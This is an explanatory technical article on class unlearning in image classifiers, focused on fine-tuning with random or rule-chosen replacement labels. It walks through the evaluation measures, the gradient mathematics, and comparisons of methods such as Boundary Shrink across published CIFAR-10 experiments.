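# Removing a class from a trained model by fine-tuning on changed labels

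## Forgetting a class in a trained classifier: the task and its measures

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "airplane", "cat" or "truck". It learns to do this from training examples, which are pictures that already have labels. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of some of those examples from the trained classifier without retraining it from scratch. When the examples are all the pictures of one class, this is called class unlearning or class-wise forgetting. One of the simplest methods is to train the classifier briefly on the pictures of that class with wrong labels, until it stops returning the right one.

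The best-known reason for removing a class is legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) argued in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* that deleting the stored records is not enough while a model trained on them remains in use, because attacks on the model can reveal whether it trained on a particular record, or reconstruct what a class looks like. In one of their examples, a model predicts bankruptcy, and anyone who can establish that a person was in its training data may learn something about that person's finances. In a face-recognition system that treats each enrolled person as a class, a single deletion request amounts to a request to remove a class.

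Other reasons for unlearning have little to do with privacy. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 18 unlearning methods, mentions erroneous data that make a model less accurate and biases that stem from part of the training data. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also includes image generators that produce nudity or other unwanted content. The owner of a model that learned from mislabelled pictures wants better predictions and may not care whether an expert could still find traces of the bad data, but a deletion request is meant to remove those traces.

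### What a classifier computes

The classifiers in question are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each picture the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. A higher logit means stronger support for the class, but logits can take any value, positive or negative, and are hard to interpret on their own. A function called softmax therefore converts the logits z₁ to z_K of K classes into probabilities:

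p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities add up to 1. With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, they are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the classifier returns the first class.

Training also requires a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the example's label. In the example above, the loss is 0.17 if the label is the first class and 3.17 if it is the third. Training uses the gradient of the loss to find how to change each weight slightly so that the loss falls, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each step pushes the logit of the example's label up and all the other logits down. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a network that has already finished its main training. The loss formula doesn't depend on whether the label is correct, so wrong labels can be used deliberately to change what the network predicts.

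Most experiments on class unlearning use small pictures and a small network. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten everyday classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures spread over 100 classes, so each class has 500 training pictures instead of 5,000. ResNet-18 is a small image network with about 11 million weights and shortcut connections between its layers, which make deep networks easier to train.

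### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set comprises the training examples whose influence the owner wants to remove. The retain set is the rest of the training data. The standard of comparison is the retrained model, a network of the same design trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Fan and colleagues call retraining the gold standard of unlearning, and most of the literature follows this view. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, state the aim formally: the unlearned model, with weights θ_u, should behave like the retrained model, with weights θ_r, so that f(θ_u) ≈ f(θ_r), without the computation that full retraining requires.

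The "naive retraining" that Graves and colleagues use as a baseline appears to continue training the existing network on the reduced data rather than train a new one from scratch. Later papers usually call this fine-tuning. It starts from weights already trained on the forget set.

Fan and colleagues needed 41.93 minutes to retrain ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without one class, and 2.45 minutes to fine-tune it with random labels. Retraining is practical at this scale, so the argument for saving computation rests on larger models and repeated requests, since an owner who relies on retraining would have to start again each time somebody invokes the right to erasure. In one of their experiments with image generators, Fan and colleagues left out the retrained model because it required too much computation. Small benchmarks are useful because researchers can retrain the model and compare the result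 with that of a faster method.

### A whole class, part of a class, scattered examples

The right outcome of forgetting depends on the kind of forget set. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes between removing a full class, a related part of a class (such as the sharks in a class "fish") and a random subset of the training data. The difference shows in forget accuracy, the share of forget-set examples to which a model still gives their original label. Mirlach and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after three kinds of removal. In the two experiments on classes, they repeated the procedure for each of the ten classes and averaged the results.

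| Left out of training | Forget accuracy of the retrained model | Test accuracy of the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| One whole class | 0.00% | 85.16% |
| Half of one class | 90.62% | 93.93% |
| A random 10% of all examples | 94.28% | 93.81% |

The accuracy is zero because no example in the retain set carries the missing label, so every training step pushes the logit of that class down and none pushes it up. When half of the class remains, the network learns from that half what the class looks like, and it classifies about nine in ten of the removed pictures correctly, as it would new pictures of a familiar class. It gets fewer right on harder data. Mirlach and colleagues removed groups of 20 classes from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, using a larger network, and the corresponding figures were 0.00%, 52.38% and 59.54%.

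A forget accuracy near zero therefore indicates success when a whole class is removed, but damage when only part of it is. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) also notes that after partial removal, a model that generalises well may still label the removed examples correctly. In the half-class experiment of Mirlach and colleagues, a method that raises the loss on the forget set reduced forget accuracy to 0.22%, compared with 90.62% for the retrained model. It also reduced accuracy on the retain set to 76.10%.

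Even when a whole class is forgotten, zero accuracy on that class does not fully describe the right result. The retrained model still has to give the forgotten pictures some label, and its choices are not random. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without automobiles and found that it labelled most automobiles as trucks.

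Papers disagree on how difficult it is to remove a class. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* considers random subsets the hardest case, because the examples to forget are so closely intertwined with those to keep. *CoUn* (2025) describes class-wise forgetting as relatively easy, since fine-tuning on the retain set alone came close to the retrained model in its experiments. But when Fan and colleagues tested the same method on CIFAR-10, forget accuracy remained at 68.31%. Mirlach and colleagues reached 0.00% with it, but accuracy on the retain set fell to 86.37%, compared with 100% for the retrained model. Differences in learning rate and training length probably explain much of this disagreement, so the description of class-wise forgetting as easy should be treated with some caution.

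### Accuracy on three sets of examples

Retain accuracy is the share of retain-set examples that a model labels correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for pictures not used in training. On CIFAR-10, retain accuracy can be high even when the model's predictions on new pictures have become less accurate, because ResNet-18 fits its training pictures almost perfectly and can recover that fit quickly.

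Test accuracy after forgetting a whole class depends on whether the test set still includes that class, so results from the two conventions are not comparable. Mirlach and colleagues keep the forgotten class in the test set. A retrained model necessarily fails on that tenth of the pictures, so its test accuracy is 85.16%, compared with 94.35% for the original model, even though it is right about 94.6% of the time on the nine remaining classes. An unlearned model that scores above 85.16% may therefore simply have forgotten less. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) excludes the forgotten class from the test set. Fan and colleagues must have done the same, since they report 92.47% for a model retrained without one of ten equally large classes, and no such model could exceed 90% with that class included.

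The abbreviation "UA", for unlearning accuracy, is even more likely to mislead, because papers define it in opposite ways. Fan and colleagues define it as 1 minus forget accuracy, so 100% means complete forgetting. In *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) and *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025), UA is forget accuracy itself, so 100% means that the model has forgotten nothing. *OFMU* (2025) uses both definitions. It gives the formula for accuracy on the forget set and states that lower is better, but also says that in practice UA is reported as 1 minus forget accuracy. It is safest to convert everything to forget accuracy. For example, Fan and colleagues report a UA of 5.24% for a model retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10. This corresponds to a forget accuracy of 94.76%, close to the 94.28% in the table above.

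### Membership inference

A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to infer whether an example was in its training data. It works because networks tend to have a lower loss on their training examples than on new ones. In Cadet and colleagues' basic version, the evaluator computes the model's loss on the forget set and on an equal number of pictures outside the training data, then trains a simple two-way classifier to separate the two groups by their losses. The desired accuracy is 0.5, which is no better than guessing, while 1.0 means perfect separation.

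Other papers report a different quantity under a similar name. In *Breaking the Trilemma* and *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), "MIA efficacy" is the share of the forget set that the attack classifies as non-members, and higher counts as better. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* reports the share classified as members, where lower counts as better. Here too, a score's closeness to the retrained model's is a better guide than whether it is high or low. Fan and colleagues appear to use the first scale, and their retrained model scores 100% when a whole class is left out of training but only 12.88% when a random tenth of the data is. In the second case, the attack wrongly classifies most of the left-out pictures as training data.

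If the forget set consists of automobiles and the comparison group contains all ten classes, a membership inference attack can succeed merely by telling automobiles from everything else. Mirlach and colleagues avoid this by comparing forgotten pictures only with unseen pictures of the same class. Even then, their main attack scored 52.39% on the original model and 50.50% on the retrained one, where 50% is chance. Because this attack barely detects the class before unlearning, its failure to detect it afterwards shows little. A simpler attack based on the loss alone did better, scoring 59.24% on the original model and 50.45% on the retrained one. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) cautions more generally that chance-level results do not by themselves prove successful unlearning, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) does not use membership inference to evaluate class removal.

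### The average gap

Because the target for each measure is the retrained model's value, many papers condense the comparison into one number. The average gap is the mean of the absolute differences between the unlearned and the retrained model, usually over four measures:

average gap = (|ΔFA| + |ΔRA| + |ΔTA| + |ΔMIA|) / 4

FA, RA and TA stand for forget, retain and test accuracy, and MIA for the membership inference score. The absolute difference is the same whether a paper uses forget accuracy or 1 minus forget accuracy.

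The average gap is convenient, but it can obscure where a method fails. When Fan and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning with random labels, the four gaps were 10.67, 0.08, 2.06 and 0.00 percentage points, an average of 3.20. Influence unlearning, which directly estimates how the weights would change without the forget set, had a similar average of 3.11. After fine-tuning with random labels, the model still gave 10.67% of the forgotten pictures their old label, but its accuracy on the retain set barely changed. Influence unlearning reduced the share of forgotten pictures given their old label to 2.98% but lost more than five points of retain accuracy. An owner who faces a deletion request would therefore choose a different method from one who wants to keep a product working.

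All of these measures depend only on the classifier's outputs. An owner could reduce forget accuracy to zero by blocking the "automobile" logit, without changing any weights. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* therefore classes forget and retain accuracy as measures of "shallow" unlearning and supplements them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the network's internal features.

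## How training on changed labels removes a class

Suppose an owner wants a CIFAR-10 classifier to stop recognising automobiles. Fine-tuning on changed labels then takes four steps:

1. Copy the trained network, so that training continues from its weights.
2. Give each of the 5,000 automobile pictures a replacement label, for example "frog" or "ship".
3. Mix these pictures with the 45,000 others, which keep their true labels, and train on the mixture in small batches.
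4. Stop after a few epochs. An epoch is one pass through all the pictures.

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 epochs, compared with 182 for retraining from scratch. Their own method, SalUn, follows the same steps but adds a saliency mask that limits updates to the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set.

The loss has one term for each set of pictures:

L(θ) = mean over the forget set of [−log p_y′(x)] + α · mean over the retain set of [−log p_y(x)]

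Here θ stands for the weights, x for a picture, y for its true label and y′ for its replacement label, and α sets how much the retain term counts. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) gives the same formula and allows α to be zero, in which case the network trains on the forget set alone. An owner who mixes all the pictures and averages the loss implicitly sets α to the ratio of retained to forgotten pictures. This ratio is 9 with 45,000 retained and 5,000 forgotten pictures, and 99 when the owner removes one class of CIFAR-100.

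The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is also hard to choose without a retrained model for comparison. For each method, Cadet and colleagues tried 300 configurations and kept the one whose accuracies were closest to the retrained model's, with a penalty for configurations that a membership inference attack could detect. An owner who is trying to avoid retraining cannot tune the method this way.

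The method also continues to train on the pictures that the owner wants to remove. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that the owner must keep a copy of the data in the meantime, but note that European rules allow up to a month for deletion. *Delete and Retain* (2025) uses random labelling as a baseline for classifying documents, and distinguishes it from retraining because every example stays in the training data.

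### Two origins and a confusion of names

Papers differ on where the method comes from. Fan and colleagues credit Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), who used it only as a baseline in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. That paper proposed adding carefully chosen noise to the weights and compared this with four simpler procedures, including fine-tuning on all the data after drawing random labels for the forget set. Golatkar and colleagues tested this fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and on a set of faces of ten celebrities, using a small convolutional network. After they removed one class, accuracy on the forget set was 11.9% for CIFAR-10 and 9.8% for the faces, and the network still classified the retain set without error.

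Graves and colleagues proposed relabelling as a method, which they called "Unlearning". To remove a class, they give each of its examples a randomly selected incorrect label and train briefly on the modified data. To remove individual examples, they replace each one with a few copies that have different wrong labels. When they removed a class from CIFAR-100, accuracy on that class was very low within two epochs and almost zero after five. When they instead fine-tuned without the class, accuracy on it was still about 40% after ten epochs.

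The same paper contains a second method, "Amnesiac Unlearning", which involves no relabelling. During the original training, the owner records how each batch changed the weights. To forget some examples, the owner subtracts the changes from every batch that contained them:

θ_new = θ − (sum of the recorded changes from those batches)

Subtracting the recorded updates does not produce the model that retraining without the deleted data would give, because each later update depended on the weights at the time. It also needs a large store of records, which the owner has to start keeping before anyone asks for a deletion. Relabelling works on any trained network whose data are still available. Graves and colleagues recommend subtraction for removing a few examples and relabelling for larger amounts of data, such as a whole class.

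Later papers sometimes treat the two as the same. For example, Santana and Cordeiro (2026) write in *Forget or Fine-tune?* that random labelling "follows the Amnesiac paradigm", although the procedure they describe is relabelling. It is therefore worth checking what a paper's "amnesiac" baseline does before comparing its results with others.

Graves and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack on a network before and after unlearning a set of individual examples. The attack identified 97.5% of them as training data before unlearning and none after one epoch of relabelling. Fine-tuning without those examples reduced the figure to 9.2% after one epoch and to zero after three, so this attack is of little use for comparing the methods beyond the first few epochs.

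### What one step does to the logits

To see why wrong labels remove a class, it helps to calculate how the loss changes with each logit. Let q_k be the target for class k: 1 for the label that the picture carries and 0 for every other class. The cross-entropy loss is then

L = −(q₁ log p₁ + … + q_K log p_K)

The softmax formula gives log p_k = z_k − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)). Since the targets add up to 1, the loss becomes

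L = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) − (q₁z₁ + … + q_K z_K)

The derivative of the first part with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is p_k. The derivative of the second part is q_k. Hence

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − q_k

Training moves against the gradient, so it changes each logit in proportion to q_k − p_k. The logit rises if the class's probability p_k is below its target q_k and falls if it is above.

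Suppose a classifier with four classes gives an automobile picture the probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), and the replacement label is "ship". The table shows the push from this label, then the average push over all three wrong labels.

| | Automobile | Truck | Ship | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Target for the label "ship" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Push from that label | −0.97 | −0.01 | +0.99 | −0.01 |
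| Average target over the wrong labels | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Average push | −0.97 | +0.323 | +0.323 | +0.323 |

Golatkar and colleagues describe the method as giving the forgotten pictures a random gradient. This is accurate for a single picture, but part of the push is the same whichever wrong label is drawn, because the automobile logit always receives −0.97. Only the class that gains is random, and over many pictures the gains even out across the other classes.

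The loss applies these pushes to the logits of one picture. But training changes the weights, which all pictures share, so a step on one automobile also moves the logits of other automobiles and, to some extent, of pictures that resemble automobiles.

### Random labels as a flat target

The loss is linear in the targets. The average loss over random labels is therefore the same as the loss for the average target. When the true label y is excluded, this gives

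average loss = −(1/(K−1)) · (sum of log p_k over all classes k other than y)

Uniform random labels thus amount, on average, to a soft target, which divides the probability among several classes. This target assigns zero to the true class and 1/(K−1) to each of the others. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the target, where it equals ln(K−1). With ten classes, this minimum is ln 9, or about 2.20.

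Some methods use the average directly instead of drawing labels. Li and Ghosh (2023), in *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning*, put every wrong label for a picture into a single batch, so that the gains are equal from the first step. Forget-Contrast-Strengthen, a method in Cadet and colleagues' benchmark, first brings the network's output on the forget set closer to a uniform distribution over all classes.

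However, a network retrained without automobiles labels most of them as trucks instead of giving a flat output. Golatkar and colleagues found this difference by measuring entropy, which is higher the more evenly a network spreads its probabilities. After random labelling, the entropy of the forgotten pictures was concentrated around the level of pure chance, unlike that of the retrained model. They warn of a "Streisand effect", in which trying to hide the pictures makes them more noticeable. An attacker could look for pictures with unusually high entropy. Choosing replacement labels by a rule instead of at random can avoid a flat target.

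### The contrast with gradient ascent

Gradient ascent, the most obvious alternative, keeps the true labels but reverses the direction of training, so the loss on the forget set rises. Its push on each logit is p_k − q_k, where q is the target for the true label. In the four-class example, the push is −0.03 for automobile and +0.01 for each other class.

In this example, the average push from random labels has exactly the same direction as the push from reversing the gradient, and is about 32 times as large. When a network is confident and correct, it has almost no loss on the picture, so there is almost no gradient to reverse. With a wrong label, the same confident prediction has a large error and therefore a large gradient.

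Relabelling pushes the true class's logit down by p_y, the probability the model assigns to that class, while gradient ascent pushes it down by 1 − p_y. As forgetting proceeds, p_y falls, so the push from relabelling weakens and the push from ascent grows. The two are equal when p_y reaches 0.5. By the time p_y has fallen to 0.03, relabelling pushes with a strength of 0.03 and ascent with 0.97.

Ascent also has no stopping point, because it minimises log p_y, which has no lower bound, and the network can always lower the true logit further. With random labels and ten classes, the average loss for a picture that starts at p_y = 0.97, with the rest spread evenly, falls from about 5.70 towards a limit of 2.20. It never reaches that limit, because p_y would have to be exactly zero, but the gradients become negligible as it gets close.

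The two methods also differ in how they raise the wrong classes. Ascent pushes up each wrong class in proportion to its current probability. If the probabilities are (0.90, 0.08, 0.01, 0.01), the second class receives 80% of the total upward push. With random labels, that class receives a slightly smaller push than the other wrong classes because it is already closer to its target.

Researchers compensate for the missing lower bound by taking much smaller steps. Santana and Cordeiro used a learning rate of 0.0001 for ascent, compared with 0.013 for random labelling, and said this was to keep the ascent from diverging. Even so, ascent became less stable as the number of mislabelled pictures to forget increased. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (2024) combines gradient ascent with smoothed labels, another kind of soft target, and reports that predictions on the forget set became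 more random.

Direct comparisons often exaggerate the advantage of random labels because they give only random labelling access to the retain set. When Cadet and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-100 from ResNet-18, ascent on the forget set alone left retain accuracy at 34%, while random labelling with the retain set kept it at about 100%. Ascent combined with training on the retain set reached 89%, so much of the difference came from the retain data rather than the labels. For whole classes, Golatkar and colleagues included the retain set with both methods and got a better result with ascent, which reduced forget accuracy to zero without any errors on the retain set.

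*Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) also argues theoretically that a flat target can lead to the wrong solution. It analyses a small network trained on data with two labels and two features. A simple feature, the shortcut, predicts the correct label for every example. A more complex feature predicts the correct label in the retain set but the opposite label in a small forget set. The network relies on the shortcut when trained on all the data, but almost entirely on the complex feature when retrained without the forget set.

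Training on random labels does not produce this change, with or without a retain term. The ratio of the shortcut's strength to that of the complex feature approaches (1−ε)/(2ε), where ε is the forget set's share of the data. For a share of 1%, the ratio is 49.5, compared with zero after retraining. With two labels at even odds, the average target is flat (50:50), and the network can meet it by keeping the shortcut and making the complex feature just strong enough to cancel it on the forgotten examples. Gradient ascent does eventually reach the same balance as retraining, but under some conditions it takes nearly as long as starting again. These results show that adding a retain term cannot always correct the effect of a flat target, but they concern a small group of examples within a two-class problem and may not hold when an image classifier forgets a whole class.

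### Choices that papers often leave unstated

"Random labelling" covers several procedures that differ in whether the true label can be drawn, whether the labels stay fixed, and whether the retain set is also used.

| | Can the true label come up? | When are the labels drawn? | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golatkar and colleagues | Unclear, but the results suggest so | Unclear | Yes |
| Graves and colleagues | No | Once | Yes |
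| Fan and colleagues | Not according to the formula | Once | Yes |
| Cadet and colleagues | Yes | Every epoch | Yes |
| Li and Ghosh | No | All wrong labels in one batch | No |
| Santana and Cordeiro | Yes | Apparently once | Yes |

**Drawing the true label.** If the new labels are drawn at random from all ten classes, about one automobile in ten keeps the label "automobile". A network that learns the assigned labels perfectly will then have a forget accuracy of about 10%, or about 1% on CIFAR-100. The 11.9% and 9.8% that Golatkar and colleagues measured fit this explanation well. So does the 10.67% that Fan and colleagues report for random labelling on CIFAR-10, even though their formula requires y′ to differ from y. Their code may have drawn from all ten classes, in which case the remaining accuracy would come from the choice of labels rather than from incomplete forgetting.

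Including the true label also changes the average target to 0.1 for every class, with a minimum loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. This weakens the method because the automobile logit starts far above the others, and a flat target pulls it down only until it is level with them. In the ideal case of small steps on the average loss, it never drops below them, so the network's confidence could fall almost to 10% while "automobile" remained its first choice. In practice, the noise of individual draws disturbs this balance, and the retain term favors the other classes.

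Fan and colleagues assign the replacement labels before training begins, while Cadet and colleagues draw new ones at every epoch and call the method successive random labels. The difference matters because networks can memorise. Cadet and colleagues cite earlier work in which large networks fitted randomly labelled pictures. With fixed labels, a network can learn to label one automobile picture "frog" and another "ship", and the loss can then fall below ln 9, even to zero.

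Early in training, fixed labels should still act much like a flat target, because each of the nine wrong labels appears on about 556 of the 5,000 automobiles and the network probably first learns what the automobiles have in common. With more epochs, the network is more likely to memorise individual pictures, which is one reason to stop early. Memorisation can make forget accuracy misleading, because with the true label excluded, accuracy on the training pictures would be zero even if the network still recognised a new automobile. The test pictures of the forgotten class are therefore a useful check.

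Redrawing the labels each epoch prevents the network from memorising them, because no picture keeps the same label. Over ten epochs, a picture receives on average about six of the nine wrong labels, and each new label conflicts with most of the earlier ones. The best the network can do is approach the flat target. Forget accuracy should then fall to zero if the draw excludes the true label. If the draw includes it, the result depends on small differences between nearly equal logits. These predictions follow from the loss, and confirming them would require an experiment that varies only when the labels are drawn.

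**Using the retain set.** *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) lists random labelling among the methods that use only the forget set. Leaving out the retain set saves time and reduces the privacy risk, but it often lowers accuracy on the retained classes. Fan and colleagues also describe their random-labelling baseline as fine-tuning on the forget set, but their run times indicate that it used the retain set too. When they removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, random labelling took 2.64 minutes and fine-tuning on the retain set alone took 2.37. The ratio of these times, 1.11, matches the ratio of all 50,000 training pictures to the 45,000 retained ones. Ten epochs on the 5,000 forgotten pictures would have taken about a quarter of a minute.

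Without a retain term, the network trains only on automobiles with wrong labels. It can lower the loss by giving the same flat answer to every picture, including ships and frogs, because no part of the loss penalises this. Doing so takes little memorisation of individual automobiles, and a low forget accuracy may only mean that the whole classifier has stopped working. Li and Ghosh trained without a retain set to remove individual pictures from a classifier of handwritten digits. After 600 removals, test accuracy had fallen from 99.02% to 97.03%. In a separate test with up to 400 removals, Adam, a common optimiser, reduced the classifier to random guessing at all three learning rates they tried.

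A retain term protects accuracy on the other nine classes by training the network to keep classifying them correctly while its answers for automobiles change. Every retain-set step also pushes the automobile logit down, so part of the forgetting comes from ordinary fine-tuning and not from the changed labels. But the network can now reduce its loss by distinguishing automobiles from everything else, since they are the only pictures with random labels, and this makes it easier to memorise the replacement labels if they are fixed.

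## Rules for choosing the replacement label

Uniform random labels train the network towards a uniform prediction for automobiles, whereas a retrained model labels most of them as trucks. Several methods try to match the retrained model more closely by using a rule to choose the replacement label. To compare these rules, suppose a four-class classifier gives one automobile picture the probabilities 0.97 for automobile, 0.02 for truck, 0.007 for ship and 0.003 for frog. Each rule sets a target for this picture, which determines which logits rise and what values they reach.

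The simplest rule gives every automobile image the same wrong label, such as "frog". A network that learns this label classifies all automobiles as frogs. The owner can choose the wrong label in advance, but anyone who sees the network consistently label automobiles as frogs can guess which class the owner removed. "Truck" would attract less attention, but someone would have to choose a suitable label for each class, and "truck" would still suit some pictures better than others.

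### Boundary Shrink

In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) looked for a label to suit each picture. They first plotted a retrained model's representations of pictures from the class left out of its training. These pictures were scattered among the clusters of the other classes, mostly near the edges, where a classifier's predictions tend to be uncertain. The researchers reasoned that an unlearned network should likewise divide the forgotten class among its neighbouring classes, which means moving the decision boundaries. The boundary between two classes consists of the inputs for which both have the same logit and no other class has a higher one.

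Boundary Shrink takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the original model's loss with respect to the picture's pixels instead of the weights. The gradient shows whether each pixel should become brighter or darker to raise the loss on the true label.
2. Change every pixel by the same amount ε in that direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y; θ₀)), where θ₀ stands for the original weights.
3. Classify the altered picture x′ with the original model.
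4. Discard x′, give its predicted class to the unaltered picture x as the replacement label, and fine-tune on the forget set.

The second step is the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to make adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Chen and colleagues use a fairly large ε and a single step because, unlike an attacker, they don't need the change to be invisible.

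For the example picture, the replacement label would probably be "truck". The truck logit is 3.9 below the automobile logit, while the frog logit is 5.8 below it, so the network has to change less to output "truck" than "frog".

The search can fail, however. Nothing in the formula ensures that the altered picture has left its class. If the original model still classifies it as an automobile, the "replacement" label is the true one, and fine-tuning strengthens what it should remove. If ε is too large, the picture may pass its nearest neighbour and land in a more distant class. Nahass, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images*, report that the single step often stalls. They replace it with many steps of decreasing size and add random noise z to the gradient g:

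δ ← δ + (c/t) · sign(g + γz)

Here δ is the total change to the picture, t counts the steps, and c and γ set the step size and the noise. Without noise, a single step gives the Boundary Shrink update. Nahass and colleagues prove that the noisy search converges to a point where the gradient is small, but this does not guarantee that the picture has crossed a boundary.

They also have a different goal, which is to maintain medical classifiers, so they require the model to misclassify the forget set even if a retrained model would classify it correctly. In one experiment, the forget set was the eye photographs taken with a particular scanner. A retrained model still classified 55% of new photographs from that scanner correctly, because it had seen the same diseases in other photographs. With their method, the model classified 10% of them correctly, and its accuracy on other photographs was 51%,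 compared with 71% after retraining.

### Boundary Expanding

The search takes time, so Chen and colleagues also propose Boundary Expanding, a faster method that skips it. This method adds one output neuron to the last layer, which gives the network an extra class that starts with no pictures. The owner labels all forgotten pictures with this temporary class, fine-tunes on them, and then deletes the neuron. Chen and colleagues expect the automobile logit to fall during training, so that after the deletion the network spreads the forgotten pictures across the other classes. No retained class receives a wrongly labelled picture, which should limit the damage to those classes.

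However, the loss does not require the automobile logit to fall below those of the other original classes. Suppose fine-tuning leaves an automobile picture with logits of 6 for automobile, 3 for truck, 1 for ship and 14 for the temporary class. The loss is then about 0.0004, so further training changes the logits very little. But once the owner deletes the temporary class's neuron, softmax gives automobile a probability of about 95%. In practice, many pictures do change class, because fine-tuning initially pushes the automobile logit down the most, as automobile has the highest probability. How many change depends on how far that logit falls before the temporary class's probability gets close to 1.

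In *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in Boundary Expanding. They froze the last layer of a ResNet-18 and trained only the layers before it, to test whether methods change the network's features or just its final step. After Boundary Expanding, the model still gave 58.44% of the forgotten training pictures their old label, and retain accuracy fell to 32.02%. With random labels, the figures were 0.82% and 93.60%. The test puts Boundary Expanding at a particular disadvantage because the method's extra neuron is in the frozen layer, but the result suggests that the method relies heavily on that layer.

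### The case against random labels

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with All-CNN, a small convolutional network, and on photographs of ten celebrities from VGGFace2 with ResNet-50, a larger network. They fine-tuned for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. Random labelling, like their own methods, used only the forget set.

| | CIFAR-10: forget accuracy | CIFAR-10: test accuracy on retained classes | Faces: forget accuracy | Faces: test accuracy on retained classes |
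|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.92% | 84.83% | 98.57% | 98.87% |
| Retrained model | 0.00% | 85.74% | 0.00% | 99.06% |
| Random labels | 10.40% | 81.81% | 4.29% | 95.14% |
| Boundary Shrink | 5.94% | 83.13% | 1.54% | 99.72% |
| Boundary Expanding | 8.96% | 81.07% | 4.22% | 97.12% |

Boundary Shrink did best among the three relabelling methods on every measure in the table. On CIFAR-10, it was 4.8 times as fast as retraining and Boundary Expanding was 29.7 times as fast. On the face dataset, the figures were 11.7 and 26.6. The speed-ups of 17 and 19 in the paper's abstract appear to be averages of the two methods' figures.

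Chen and colleagues explain the advantage by arguing that random labels shift the boundaries of the retained classes at random, which lowers accuracy on those classes. This is only partly convincing. The random draws largely even out over 5,000 pictures, so their combined effect is not random. That effect could still do harm, because it raises the frog logit on pictures that look nothing like frogs. But if labels from unrelated classes caused most of the damage, Boundary Expanding should have avoided it, since it never uses the retained classes as labels. Yet it preserved slightly less accuracy than random labels did on CIFAR-10, though it preserved more on the faces.

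Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, again without the retain set. Test accuracy on the retained classes fell from 95.31% to 84.56% with Boundary Shrink and to 82.18% with random labels, so the choice of label explains only about 2 of the 13 points lost with random labels. When they removed several classes of CIFAR-100 at once, Boundary Shrink retained more accuracy than random labels for 5 and 20 classes but less for 2 and 10. Their results also contradict the claim that random labels remove a class less completely, since accuracy on new pictures of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class was 1.60% with random labels and 4.50% with Boundary Shrink. The 10.40% that Chen and colleagues measured may be partly due to a random draw that could return the true label.

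Whether fine-tuning includes the retain set matters more than the choice between these two rules. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* reports a test accuracy of 77.31% after removing a class of CIFAR-100 with random labelling that apparently included the retain set, compared with 50.03% for Boundary Shrink. An owner who can still use the retain set therefore has little reason to avoid random labels to protect the retained classes.

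Chen and colleagues also argue that random labels make the forgotten pictures conspicuous, because the network becomes far more uncertain about them than a retrained model would be. The evidence for this is stronger, since their entropy plots show the difference and agree with what Golatkar and colleagues had found. Chen and colleagues add that the network assigns all of the forgotten pictures to one class. This is compatible with high entropy if the network gives every class nearly the same probability but slightly favours the same one for every picture, but the paper gives no counts.

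Boundary Shrink does not fully remove the problem. "Boundary Unlearning", the paper that introduced the method, predicts that the network will be moderately unsure about forgotten pictures because they end up close to the new boundary. But when a picture of an automobile is relabeled "truck", the new label is still a hard target, and the loss is lowest when the network is certain of it. The picture stays near the boundary only if training stops early. With more epochs or a higher learning rate, Boundary Shrink would train the network to call automobiles trucks with high confidence.

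### Soft targets

A soft target can set the level of uncertainty directly. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, take it from an untrained network of the same design, which they call the incompetent teacher. The original model acts as a second, competent teacher for the retained pictures. The network to be changed, the student, starts as a copy of the original model and learns to imitate one teacher or the other:

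L(x) = KL(untrained ‖ student) if x is in the forget set
L(x) = KL(original ‖ student) if x is in the retain set

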